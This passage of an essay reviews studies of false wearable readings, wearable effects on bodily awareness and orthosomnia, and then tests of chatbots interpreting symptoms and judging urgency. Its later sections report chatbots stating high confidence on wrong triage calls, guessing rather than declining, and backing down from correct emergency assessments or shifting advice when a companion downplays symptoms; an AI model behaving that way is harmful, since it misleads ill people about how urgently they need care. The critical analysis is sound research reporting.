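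Their brain activity also changed, but it did not always match what they believed. Slow "delta" waves in the waking brain, a marker of the need for sleep, increased after a short night, though less in people who thought they had slept for eight hours. People who wrongly believed they had had a short night showed no increase. So if the result holds, a false belief can slow someone's reactions without producing this sign of lost sleep. Rahman and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and ask for studies with outcomes chosen in advance. That seems reasonable, since their study had 16 people and the larger insomnia study found no effect on vigilance.

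### Four weeks of false step counts

Most of these experiments lasted a day or less. *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* (Zahrt, Evans and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer one. Adults wore an Apple Watch that recorded their steps for a week without showing them, and then an app on the watch displayed a step count for four weeks. The count was accurate for one group, 40% too low for a second and 40% too high for a third, so someone who walked 7,000 steps would see 7,000, 4,200 or 9,800. A fourth group saw accurate counts and learned to take a more positive view of their activity.

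Compared with people who saw accurate step counts, those who saw falsely low counts came to think their activity was less adequate for their health. Their self-esteem and mental health scores declined slightly, while the accurate group's rose. They also reported eating more fatty food and less fruit and vegetables. They walked no less than before, so less walking can't explain these differences.

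Average resting heart rate rose by 3.9 beats a minute in the group with deflated counts, compared with 0.8 in the group with accurate counts, and blood pressure also rose relative to the accurate group. Discouragement is a doubtful explanation for the rise in heart rate, because it was similar, at 3.6 beats, in the group with inflated counts, who had no reason to be discouraged. That group was a poor test of good news, though, because the inflated counts didn't make people think better of their activity than accurate counts did. The differences in heart rate and blood pressure between the deflated and accurate groups were also barely significant, at p = 0.049 and p = 0.048.

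Zahrt and colleagues did not correct for the number of outcomes they tested, and they describe all their results as preliminary. Apart from the check on people's beliefs about their activity, they compared the low-count and accurate groups on 17 outcomes and found six significant differences. Chance alone would produce about one on average, so it is unlikely to explain all six. However, related outcomes such as self-esteem and mental health tend to rise and fall together, so a chance difference in one could also appear in others. The diet and mood results are more believable as a group than individually, and they are self-reported.

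The final sample of 162 excluded 45 people, most because they had not completed the study and 11 because they had become strongly suspicious of the counts. Excluding suspicious people is sensible when studying how a false reading affects those who believe it, but it makes the study less useful for estimating how many people would believe one.

### Changed feelings and changed answers

Demand effects threaten nearly all of these experiments, and the usual check, asking participants afterwards whether they suspected the reading was false, does little to rule them out. None of Iodice's cyclists had noticed, and 88% of the students in each of the placebo sleep experiments said they had fully believed their result. But people who believe a reading have the most reason to defer to it when they answer. A cyclist who hears his heart racing and trusts the sound may decide that an effort he would have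 rated 14 must have been a 15.

The problem also affects tasks that seem to measure sensation more directly. *Individual differences in sensory and expectation driven interoceptive processes* notes that changing people's beliefs about their heart rate changes how many beats they report feeling in the heartbeat counting task. They might feel more beats, or they might only use their new belief to guess how many they missed.

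Reporting a symptom also requires a person to decide how strong a sensation must be before it is worth mentioning. *From sensation to action*, which examines heart monitors that patients trigger themselves, distinguishes this threshold from the strength of the evidence a person senses. A worrying reading could make a flutter in the chest feel stronger, or make the patient more willing to report the same flutter. In that research, physical activity reliably aroused the body but had little association with patients' use of the trigger, so a change in the body doesn't guarantee a report.

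The one-sided results count against the simplest kind of demand effect. If cyclists had just converted the sound into a number, slow heartbeats should have lowered their ratings as much as fast ones raised them. But the results might also be one-sided because people find it easier to defer to a reading that makes them seem hard-working than to one that makes them seem lazy. In the insomnia study, participants still rated themselves as more tired in the evening, many hours after the false feedback. A passing wish to agree with the watch would probably have faded by then, but participants could still have been influenced by remembering that it had recorded a bad night.

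A stronger test would let people set the intensity themselves instead of asking them for a number. Iodice and colleagues expect that people who feel a false increase in effort will choose easier exercise, but they did not test this because they fixed the intensity. An experimenter could hide the resistance setting and ask cyclists to adjust it until the ride felt as hard as an earlier one. If fast heartbeats made them choose a lighter setting, even when they were paid for matching the earlier ride exactly, deliberate deference would be a less likely explanation. They could still be trying to correct for what they believed about their hearts, but they would not know which setting to choose.

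## Whether wearables weaken attention to the body

The runner took a year to form the habit of opening her app before asking herself how she felt. Experiments with false feedback test the effects of a reading over hours or weeks, so they reveal little about a change this slow.

The displacement claim is that habitual use of readings lowers a person's interoceptive attention, interoceptive accuracy or trust in bodily signals. Each of these can change without the others. For instance, a man might feel his heartbeat as clearly as ever but stop believing what he feels. People may also get out of the habit of attending to their bodies without losing the ability to do so. A runner who usually relies on her watch might still notice her tiredness when its battery is flat.

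### The case for displacement

Weller, Cassin and Maury (2026), in *Somatic Intelligence*, describe how displacement could happen. Someone feels her heart racing and looks at her watch to confirm it. Over time the confirmation comes to matter more than the feeling, and eventually she consults only the watch. Weller and colleagues call this "somatic offloading" and its long-term result "somatic debt", a weaker ability to detect and interpret sensations without the device.

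Researchers interviewed nine people in the UK, France and the US. Five were women who used wearables and also practised attending to their bodies. The other four were somatic psychotherapists, whose work includes directing clients' attention to bodily sensations. One of the users, Elisa, had insomnia and an Oura ring that kept displaying advice to take it easy. She went days without exercising, although she knew this was probably a bad idea.

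Elisa's story is good evidence that people follow advice they doubt, but weaker evidence of displacement, because she still had her own view of what her body needed. She also told the interviewers that her readiness score was imperfect enough to keep her "in charge of feeling it for myself".

Other users thought their devices had made them better at sensing their own bodies. Tori, who had chronic fatigue after long COVID, learned from a Polar device to recognise different kinds of exertion. Annie said she had learned from her Fitbit how her body feels after a night with more deep or REM sleep. But wrist-worn devices identify sleep stages poorly, so she may be misinterpreting her sensations even though she pays more attention to them and feels surer of what they mean.

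Nine interviews can't show how often any of this happens. Weller and colleagues chose users who were practised at noticing their bodies, and these may be the people least likely to lose the habit. Their definition of somatic offloading is also so broad that it includes following a guided meditation, which may train the attention that offloading is supposed to erode. They accept that offloading need not lead to any loss.

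As evidence of loss, they cite athletes whose reliance on wearables had dulled their ability to "run by feel". In the source, Boldi and Rapp's chapter in *Quantifying the Body* (2022), the elite athletes saw this weakness in other people and did not report it in themselves. The chapter draws on interviews with eight amateur and twelve elite athletes, which Rapp and Tirabeni had published earlier. One elite athlete complained that younger or non-professional athletes can't run slowly for an hour when told to without a watch to show them that they are running slowly.

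Those other people may never have had the ability. Pacing by feel takes years to learn, and beginners presumably ran too fast before heart rate monitors were available. To show that the watch is responsible, a researcher would have to compare them with beginners who had trained for as long without one. Boldi and Rapp suggest that trackers may prevent amateurs from developing the finer awareness that elite athletes have. That seems more plausible than the loss of an established skill, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

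The same interviews also support the opposite view. Eight of the twelve elite athletes thought a tracker could help people learn to read their sensations. One described checking the watch during training, memorising how the body felt in a given heart rate zone, and finding that zone by feel in a race without the watch. The amateurs relied more heavily on their devices. Seven of the eight were keen to let the device regulate the rhythm of their workouts, and only two mentioned sensations.

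Losing a feel for effort may not make an athlete slower. One elite cyclist used a power meter, which measures the work the legs are doing, and knew that 390 watts was sustainable for 40 minutes of climbing. The cyclist reported never being wrong about this, but disliked being turned into a machine. Someone could reasonably regret losing a bodily skill that an instrument has made unnecessary for winning races.

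### First-time users before and after

If wearables displace attention to the body, that attention should fall after people start using them. Busch and colleagues (2020) tested this in a six-week randomised trial. They found no change in how much people trusted their bodies or listened to them, according to Boldi, Silacci and colleagues (2023) in *Exploring the impact of commercial wearable activity trackers on body awareness*.

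Random assignment makes that comparison fair, but the trial lasted only six weeks, and the participants aimed to walk 10,000 steps a day. A step count gives people little reason to stop noticing hunger or fatigue. Boldi and colleagues describe the trial as using a Fitbit in one place and only a fitness app in another, and the trial's title refers to an app. If the participants had no readings of their hearts or sleep, the trial is weak evidence about devices that provide them.

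In a longer study of their own, Boldi and colleagues gave Fitbits to 225 students in Lausanne who had never used a fitness tracker and asked them to wear the devices for four months. Another 96 students received no device. Everyone filled in the MAIA questionnaire at the start and the end. Its eight scales run from 0 to 5. The intervals in the table are calculated from the study's published standard deviations.

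| MAIA scale | Change with Fitbit | Change without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing sensations | +0.06 | −0.02 | 0.08 (−0.10 to 0.26) |
| Listening to the body | +0.13 | +0.02 | 0.11 (−0.13 to 0.35) |
| Trusting the body | +0.19 | +0.06 | 0.13 (−0.08 to 0.34) |
| Awareness of emotion in the body | +0.32 | 0.00 | 0.32 (0.12 to 0.52) |
| Self-regulation | +0.06 | −0.16 | 0.22 (0.00 to 0.44) |
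| Total of all eight scales | +0.56 | −0.58 | 1.13 (0.40 to 1.86) |

Boldi and colleagues conclude that the Fitbit increased awareness of bodily sensations. This describes their results loosely, because scores on the scale for noticing sensations did not change reliably. The clearest rise was in awareness of how emotions show up in the body. The difference in total scores gives an effect size of 0.36, between small and medium, relative to the spread of the students' changes. Relative to the wider spread of their scores, the difference is about 0.25 standard deviations.

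The top three rows matter most for the displacement claim, and none of them shows a fall. The confidence intervals allow a relative loss of at most about 0.1 points, roughly a tenth of the standard deviation among the students. If the two groups were comparable, four months with a Fitbit did not appreciably reduce how much the average student reported noticing, listening to or trusting their body.

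It is doubtful that the Fitbit and control groups were comparable. Boldi and colleagues did not assign students to them at random. The Fitbit group took part from May to September 2020, and the control group in the same months a year later. Using the same months controlled for season, but not for differences between a summer early in the pandemic and the next one. On a body image questionnaire scored from 19 to 95, the Fitbit group began with an average of 72 and the control group with 58. A gap that large suggests that the groups were very different or that the questionnaire was given or scored differently.

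The groups also began with different levels of bodily awareness. The Fitbit group's total score rose from 22.8 to 23.4 while the control group's fell from 24.2 to 23.6, so they finished almost level. The Fitbit's apparent benefit is mostly the closing of this initial gap, which would happen without any effect of the device if chance had made the Fitbit group's first scores too low and the control group's too high.

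Attrition is another problem. Boldi and colleagues mention withdrawals but do not say how many students withdrew. Students who found the device upsetting, or who felt that it interfered with their connection to their bodies, had the most reason to withdraw, so their absence could hide harm.

Only women showed the gain, with their total rising by 1.81 points relative to women without a device. Among men, the difference was −0.19 points. Boldi and colleagues decided to compare the sexes only after interviews suggested that women reflected more on their sensations, so the result needs to be replicated.

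A questionnaire also can't detect every kind of displacement. A student who sees her heart rate every day may rate herself as more in touch with her body without feeling anything more than before. This study didn't measure how accurately participants sensed their bodies. In a bachelor's thesis, *The Impact of Real-Time Stress Feedback on Perceived Stress*, de Jong (2025) likewise found no significant effect of wearable feedback on interoception, but the experiment lasted only two weeks.

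### Checking readings against the body

People who have used wearables for longer often judge the device's readings by their own sensations. For *Wearing Trust* (2026), Meng, Liu and colleagues interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used health wearables for at least four months. One took a bad sleep score seriously only on days when they felt really tired. Another believed a high heart rate reading after exercise, when they could feel their heart pounding, but thought a similar reading was exaggerated when they felt nothing unusual.

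They also used much poorer evidence. One person chose the more expensive of two similar devices, believing that a cheap one couldn't measure accurately. Another distrusted a device that displayed only a heart rate and preferred one with graphs, despite being unable to explain them.

In a smaller study, *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD* (2026), Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues asked eight heart patients aged 64 to 82 to keep a diary for a week and then interviewed them. The patients said they gave more weight to their sensations than to the numbers they tracked when deciding whether to exercise or rest.

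One of Dai and colleagues' examples fits poorly with the idea that wearable users put their bodies first. A 73-year-old woman became short of breath, saw that her blood oxygen was still high, and decided to sit and relax instead of seeking help. Dai and colleagues use the episode to illustrate how wearables reassure people. But she relied on the reading to decide, and a normal oxygen level does not rule out a heart problem. People can sincerely believe that they put their bodies first and still defer to a device when they are frightened, and interviews alone may not reveal this.

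Meng and colleagues point out that checking a reading against a sensation can reinforce an error if the sensation is misleading. The check can also fail because the reading influences the sensation. Suppose a device and its wearer each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 36% of cases and both are wrong in 16%. When they agree, they are right 69% of the time (36 / 52), so agreement is a good reason for more confidence.

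Now suppose the wearer looks at the screen first and her feeling shifts to match it. She and the device then always agree, but they are right only 60% of the time. The comparison is now worthless as a check, but the constant agreement makes it feel more convincing. To benefit from the comparison, she has to decide how she feels before she looks.

These two studies count against the idea that wearables inevitably weaken people's attention to their bodies. But the participants were over 60 and had lived mostly without wearables, and many had learned to recognise the symptoms of a chronic illness. Someone who starts getting sleep scores at 14 might never form the habit of checking them against how they feel.

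### Orthosomnia

For some users, the problem is too much attention to the body. Weller and colleagues cite research linking health anxiety to paying close attention to internal bodily signals without perceiving them as accurately, and they worry that wearables may increase attention without improving accuracy.

Baron, Abbott and colleagues saw three patients with the sleep version of this problem and called it orthosomnia in *Orthosomnia* (2017). The word means "correct sleep", and Rush University's *sleep trackers can prompt sleep problems* explains that it is modelled on orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating. The patients linked their tracker data to how tired they felt during the day, which could lead to a perfectionistic pursuit of ideal sleep.

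The patients still consulted their bodies. Baron and colleagues report that the tracker data often felt more consistent with the patients' experience than polysomnography did. The patients checked both instruments against their own sense of how they had slept and trusted the less accurate one. The older adults in China used the same kind of check, but for the sleep patients it made a misleading reading harder to correct.

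Pham (2026), in the clinical review *Orthosomnia*, explains that people fall asleep most easily when they are calm and not trying to, so monitoring sleep and making an effort to improve it can keep them awake. A nightly score gives that effort a target. Pham adds that the preoccupation with sleep may be part of a broader perfectionism that extends beyond wearables. If so, some of these patients would have worried about their sleep even without a wearable.

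Three patients at a sleep clinic can't show how common orthosomnia is. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* (Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2024) gave the first estimate, from a survey of 523 adults. People counted as cases if they regularly used a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, did not have severe general anxiety, and scored high on a questionnaire about worry over sleep. On the questionnaire's scale of 10 to 50, a cutoff of 40 classed 3.0% of the sample as cases, a cutoff of 35 classed 8.6%, and a cutoff of 30 classed 14.0%.

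This definition doesn't require the worry to have anything to do with the tracker. A woman who has worried about her sleep since childhood could meet it by buying a watch. The lowest cutoff for worry, a score of 30, also excludes few people. Of the 83 people who met the other three conditions, 73 reached it. The median score among people without trackers was also 30, so at least half of them reached it too. The sample was 81% female with a median age of 21, so it is a poor guide to the general population.

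Tracker users did worry more about sleep, with a median score of 35. They also seem to have been more anxious in general. By subtraction from the numbers Jahrami and colleagues report, 50 of the 187 tracker users (27%) had severe general anxiety, compared with 56 of the 336 other people (17%). Perhaps anxious people are more likely to buy trackers, but a survey taken at one time can't distinguish that from trackers making people anxious.

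The same uncertainty affects *Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time*, a study of runners in the 2016 London Marathon. Runners who used sleep trackers were less satisfied with their sleep. The paper suggests that they may have been trying too hard to sleep well, or that inaccurate trackers gave them a falsely bad impression of their sleep. The second suggestion needs some support, because trackers more often overestimate sleep. Alternatively, runners who slept badly may have bought trackers to find out why.

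### Worry about the heart

Heart readings seem to frighten people more than sleep readings do. Boldi and colleagues interviewed 20 of their Fitbit wearers, and none became alarmed when a sleep reading conflicted with how they felt. But when they noticed an odd feeling in the chest, they often checked the device immediately. They calmed down if the reading looked normal, but became more anxious and kept checking if it seemed to confirm that something was wrong.

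One man with panic attacks discovered that his heart was beating much more slowly than it felt, and that the attacks were shorter than he had thought. He was better off because an accurate reading had corrected what he felt. A woman who felt dizzy on a morning train was frightened when her Fitbit showed 62 beats a minute, which she thought was far too low, although it is an ordinary resting heart rate. Her device may have been accurate, but she didn't know how to interpret the number.

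A warning can also remind people who already have a heart condition that they are ill. One patient in the study by Dai and colleagues did not want such reminders in front of him all the time. Another complained that his app alerted him to a problem but gave him little information.

Weller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosman and colleagues as evidence that persistent tracking can increase anxiety and preoccupation with symptoms. The study involved 172 people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that many watches try to detect. But the researchers did not randomly assign patients to wear a device, so the association could run in either direction. Patients who feel frequent palpitations have more reason both to worry and to buy a watch, and they may also get more alerts because their hearts are more often out of rhythm. Wearers would then worry more than other patients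 even if the watches had no effect.

Worry could lead a patient to buy a watch, and its alerts could then worry him further and make him check more often. To find out how much the alerts contribute to worry and checking, researchers could give similar patients the same watch and turn on the alerts for a randomly chosen half.

### Guided sleep feedback in the NITE trial

Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023) ran a trial of roughly this kind for sleep, the Novel Insomnia Treatment Experiment (NITE), and reported it in *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables improve insomnia?* They recruited 113 people with significant insomnia symptoms. If sleep data always fed worry, these people should have been especially vulnerable.

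All participants were to wear a Fitbit for five weeks, and most also used a headband that recorded brain activity. The researchers randomly assigned 57 people to see their Fitbit sleep data. This group also had a session with a provisional psychologist about why people's impressions of their sleep can differ from a sensor's estimates, and received weekly reports that plotted their sleep diaries against the devices' data. The other 56 wore the same devices with the sleep data hidden, and had a session on sleep and good sleeping habits. Five people in each group did not complete the final questionnaires.

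At the end, the group with guided feedback scored 11.2 on the Insomnia Severity Index, which runs from 0 to 28, and the control group scored 13.3. The difference was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.6), with an effect size of 0.51. The feedback group also reported less disturbed sleep. The groups did not differ reliably in fatigue, depression, anxiety or arousal before sleep.

People who received the feedback ended up no better than the control group at judging how long they had slept. At the start, participants' diaries recorded an average of 39 minutes less sleep than the Fitbit did. By the end, the gap had shrunk to about 15 minutes in both groups, so the benefit probably didn't come from a more accurate sense of sleep. Some participants said the information had reduced their worry or persuaded them that their sleep was not as bad as they remembered.

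That reassurance may have rested partly on an error. Spina and colleagues note that the Fitbit overestimates sleep in people with insomnia. At the start, it recorded an average of 6 hours 53 minutes, compared with 6 hours 34 minutes for the headband, though not everyone wore the headband. If the Fitbit showed that someone had slept longer than she thought, her own estimate might have been more accurate.

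Participants knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own insomnia, so their expectations may have influenced the result. No group saw the data without guidance, so the trial can't show what happens to the many people who buy a tracker and interpret its data alone. The trial also excluded anyone who had used a Fitbit or the headband in the previous month, which would have kept out many people already preoccupied with their scores. Anxiety fell in the control group but not clearly in the feedback group. This difference could be due to chance, but Spina and colleagues suggest that sleep data without help for worry might keep anxiety going.

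Other trials are less encouraging. *Effectiveness of Wearable Digital Therapeutics in Improving Sleep Outcomes* pooled 16 randomised trials with 910 participants and found small improvements in some measures, such as how long people thought they had slept, but no significant improvement in overall insomnia severity. NITE is still good evidence that seeing sleep data doesn't have to make insomnia worse, though the guidance may have been what made the data safe.

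### A direct test of displacement

None of these studies tested how well long-term users of a device could sense their bodies without it. The closest is a 2020 study by Homewood, described by Boldi and colleagues, which removed a menstrual-tracking app from a group of women who had been using it. Some said they lost certainty and control over their bodies and found particular sensations harder to explain. They may have lost an ability they once had or missed a useful record, as anyone might miss a calendar. Telling which would require knowing how well they interpreted the same sensations before using the app.

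A better test would recruit people who have never owned a wearable and give them all the same watch. For a year, the researchers would hide the readings from a randomly chosen half, as Spina and colleagues did for five weeks. Another group with no watch would show whether merely wearing one makes people think about their bodies. The researchers would test everyone before and after that year, each time over several weeks in which no one saw any readings.

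To measure attention, the researchers could text people at random times to ask what they were noticing, as Poerio and colleagues did. To measure accuracy, they could ask people each morning how long they had slept, or ask runners to hold a set effort by feel while a hidden monitor recorded their heart rate. They could measure trust by giving people a reading that conflicts with their own judgement and seeing which one they act on.

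The accuracy tests should check whether a person's sleep estimates rise after long nights and fall after short ones. A man who has learned from his watch that he usually sleeps 6 hours 50 minutes can give that answer every morning and be nearly right on average, without noticing anything about any particular night. The heartbeat counting task would have the same weakness.

If displacement is real, people who saw their readings should do worse on these tests than people whose readings were hidden. A gap that closed within a few weeks would suggest a habit of not paying attention, while a lasting gap would suggest a lost ability. The colonoscopy studies did not settle this question for doctors.

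To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group at the end of the trial. They would have to recruit more than that, because many people stop wearing their devices within a year. They should test those people too, since some may have stopped because the device made it harder to rely on their own judgement, which is the effect the trial is meant to detect.

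Even this trial would mostly test whether adults lose a skill they already have. Researchers could test whether wearables stop people from acquiring such a skill by randomly assigning beginners to learn to run with or without a watch for a season, then asking them all to run slowly for an hour without one.

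## Asking a chatbot what symptoms and health data mean

Unlike a watch, a chatbot such as ChatGPT takes no measurements. Its language model, a program trained to produce text, interprets the body from whatever the user types, uploads or connects. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Most of them lack the training that helps doctors who consult such models spot a bad answer.

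### From a tight chest to an answer

Suppose a 36-year-old man with asthma starts wheezing one evening. He has used his reliever inhaler four times without relief, and he asks a chatbot what to do.

A man who asks a chatbot about his asthma first has to describe what he feels. "My chest feels a bit tight" doesn't convey that the tightness is much worse than it was an hour ago. He also has to decide what to mention, and he may leave out that his inhaler isn't helping if he doesn't know that this is a warning sign.

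A nurse on the phone could hear a man stop for breath in the middle of a sentence, but a chatbot can't hear that in a typed message. The nurse would also ask about his inhaler. A chatbot can ask too, but if it answers straight away, its advice has to suit anyone who might have typed the same words. He might add an oxygen reading from his watch without knowing how inaccurate it could be.

The answer may include four possible causes, advice to sit upright, and conditions under which he should go to hospital. He then has to work out whether those conditions apply to him.

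Suppose noticing, describing, interpreting and acting on a symptom each go right 90% of the time, independently. All four then go right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Testing a model on a complete written case measures only the interpretation step.

### Members of the public with a model's help

An Oxford-led team tested more of this chain in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and what level of care was needed. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked.

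When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the people who used their own sources.

Participants often left out important details and often failed to pick out a correct suggestion the model had made. In one extreme case, two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

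Most of this is not automation bias, because someone who overlooks the model's correct suggestion is relying on it too little or can't tell which of its suggestions to rely on. The participants were also acting out a scenario. A person who is really ill has more to report and more reason to keep asking, though they may be too frightened to describe their symptoms well.

All three models date from 2024. Newer models may recover some of the lost information by asking better questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, which it offers to free users, improved at this. But the user still has to notice the symptom and act on the answer.

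### Trust in inaccurate advice

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied how lay people judge medical answers. They took patients' questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer the same questions. Four physicians sorted the model's answers into more and less accurate ones. The researchers ran three experiments with about 100 people each. In one, 96 participants rated answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them.

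| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, more accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, less accurate | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The more accurate AI answers scored higher than the doctors' answers on validity and trust, and the less accurate ones scored about the same as the doctors'. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ reliably between the three types of answer. In another experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half the time.

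These results are less alarming than they first look, because "less accurate" usually meant that most of the physicians had doubts about an answer, which could make it vague rather than dangerous. The doctors' replies were short forum posts, and six other physicians who did not know the source rated them about as accurate as the AI's answers overall. It is more worrying that lay readers' trust in the two kinds of AI answer differed by only 0.2 points, although physicians could tell them apart. Still, the participants were imagining themselves as patients, so the experiment measured what they said they would do.

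### Confident answers and guesses

A chatbot's stated confidence may not warn users when its judgement is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots had to rate their confidence in each judgement of urgency. Of 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were high, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots judged less urgent than they were.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, measures how often they guess. Its AA-Omniscience test asks hard factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI described in July 2026 as its strongest model yet for health, had a rate of 92% at maximum effort. The rate fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra in September.

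The rate varies widely among current models. In late October, Artificial Analysis put it at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 59% at maximum effort.

These figures are percentages of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not of all the answers it gives. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly. The model with a hallucination rate of 59% gives a wrong answer to about 24% of all questions, so 28% of the answers it gives are wrong. The model with a rate of 4% gives a wrong answer to 1.6% of questions, so under 3% of its answers are wrong. It also declines to answer 38% of the time, which may annoy users, but they then know when to look elsewhere.

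Health is only one of several subjects in AA-Omniscience, alongside law and software engineering, and recalling an obscure fact is a different task from judging whether a wheezing man needs an ambulance. The results do show that a model giving an answer is poor evidence that the answer is correct, and that how poor depends heavily on the model.

### Judging urgency

The man with asthma mainly needs to know how soon to get help. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health on this kind of judgement in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The test took place in January 2026, days after OpenAI launched the consumer health service, which then ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The researchers varied details such as the patient's race and whether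 a friend had played down the symptoms, producing 960 responses. In each response, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

ChatGPT Health chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). But those 64 responses covered only diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and an asthma attack much like the man's. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

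Adding measurements mostly made the advice less urgent. This helped with minor complaints, where the rate of excessive caution fell from 95% to 34%. For emergencies, the error rate was 47% with symptoms alone and 56% with measurements, a difference that could be due to chance. All five errors on ketoacidosis occurred when the message included laboratory results, and one response described the patient's potassium and creatinine levels as reassuring. Someone who adds a normal-looking watch reading to a worrying symptom could also get advice that isn't urgent enough.

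Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that the chatbot had to pick a letter in the test and was not allowed to ask questions. They ran the basic version of the same 60 cases through six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergency cases, the error rate was 17% with the original format. When they rewrote the cases in a patient's style, the rate was 21% if the models had to choose a letter and 50% if they could answer freely.

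The errors behind the 50% were milder than the figure sounds, because every free answer counted as an error still recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two. The answers on symptoms alone typically recommended going the same day and explained when to go straight to the emergency department. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers also doubted that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, needed to go there at once, though the three physicians who set the original standard thought he did. Asthma accounted for most of the original errors, so the 52% depends heavily on who is right about that patient.

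About 60% of all the free answers made the advice depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. That is reasonable at the start of a conversation, but it leaves part of the judgement to someone who asked because they couldn't make it themselves, and who may never reply.

A longer conversation can also make the advice worse. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests in which simulated patients exchanged several messages with health chatbots built for use in South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but then backed down from that assessment. The developers fixed these faults before releasing the chatbots or expanding their use. Simulations can reveal such faults but can't show how common they are among real users. Bean and colleagues also found that simulated patients did not predict the failures that occurred with real people.

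In the test of ChatGPT Health, a companion's opinion also changed some answers. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency shifted in 13% of responses with such an opinion and 3% of those without one. Nearly all of the shifted answers stayed within what the physicians considered acceptable.

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three models 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, then asked the same questions again several days later (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Respiratory physicians judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. Of the 50 questions that described emergencies, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash of 8 and Grok 4.1 of 11. Each model's two answers to a question were clinically consistent 94%, 89% and 85% of the time, respectively.

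Those error rates are far below 52%, but the two tests used different cases and scoring, so the gap doesn't measure progress. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, a 2023 study, compared two models on the same 37 emergency department patients and found that unsafe advice fell from 41% with ChatGPT 3.5 to 22% with ChatGPT 4.0. Models have improved a great deal since, and GPT-6.2 Astra and the Gemini 4 models are newer than any in these tests of urgency.

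Xiao and colleagues excluded questions too incomplete to support a clinical judgement. That made scoring fair, but it also removed the kind of message the man with asthma might send.

### Getting people to care

An imperfect chatbot can still prompt people to go to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a British pilot study with ten written cases, found that ChatGPT and Gemini identified all five emergencies. Their mistakes on the other cases included recommending more urgent care than necessary. ChatGPT Health did the same for 65% of minor complaints, mostly by suggesting a doctor's appointment, but recommended the emergency department for none of them. Some excess caution is worth the time and money spent on unneeded appointments, because a missed stroke can be fatal.

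How much a chatbot helps depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose 100 people have an emergency and 40 of them would have gone to hospital anyway. If a chatbot tells 92 to go and the other eight to stay home, and everyone follows its advice, 52 more people get there. If 95 would have gone anyway, the same chatbot does harm, because three fewer people go. Xiao and colleagues had no comparison group answering without a model, so their results can't show which case is closer to the truth. Bean and colleagues had such a group and found no benefit from the models of 2024.

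Chatbots can also help people understand what they already know. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* notes that a web search returns scattered pages and often displays frightening diagnoses prominently, which can increase health anxiety. A chatbot can combine the information and answer follow-up questions, and users say this helps them make sense of their symptoms. In a testimonial chosen by OpenAI, an early user of its service describes turning years of scattered records into a timeline to show a physical therapist. This is a sensible task, and the user can check the timeline against the records.

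### Connecting a watch to a chatbot

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced a separate space in ChatGPT for health conversations and data. In July the company launched a broader version for adults in the US. Users can connect medical records from many American hospitals and Apple Health, which collects data from phones and watches. ChatGPT can then use this information in any conversation, including one about dinner. OpenAI says the service is designed to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

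According to the company's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can also send an update when it detects a new trend in the data. The user may then receive an interpretation before noticing any symptom or thinking to ask.

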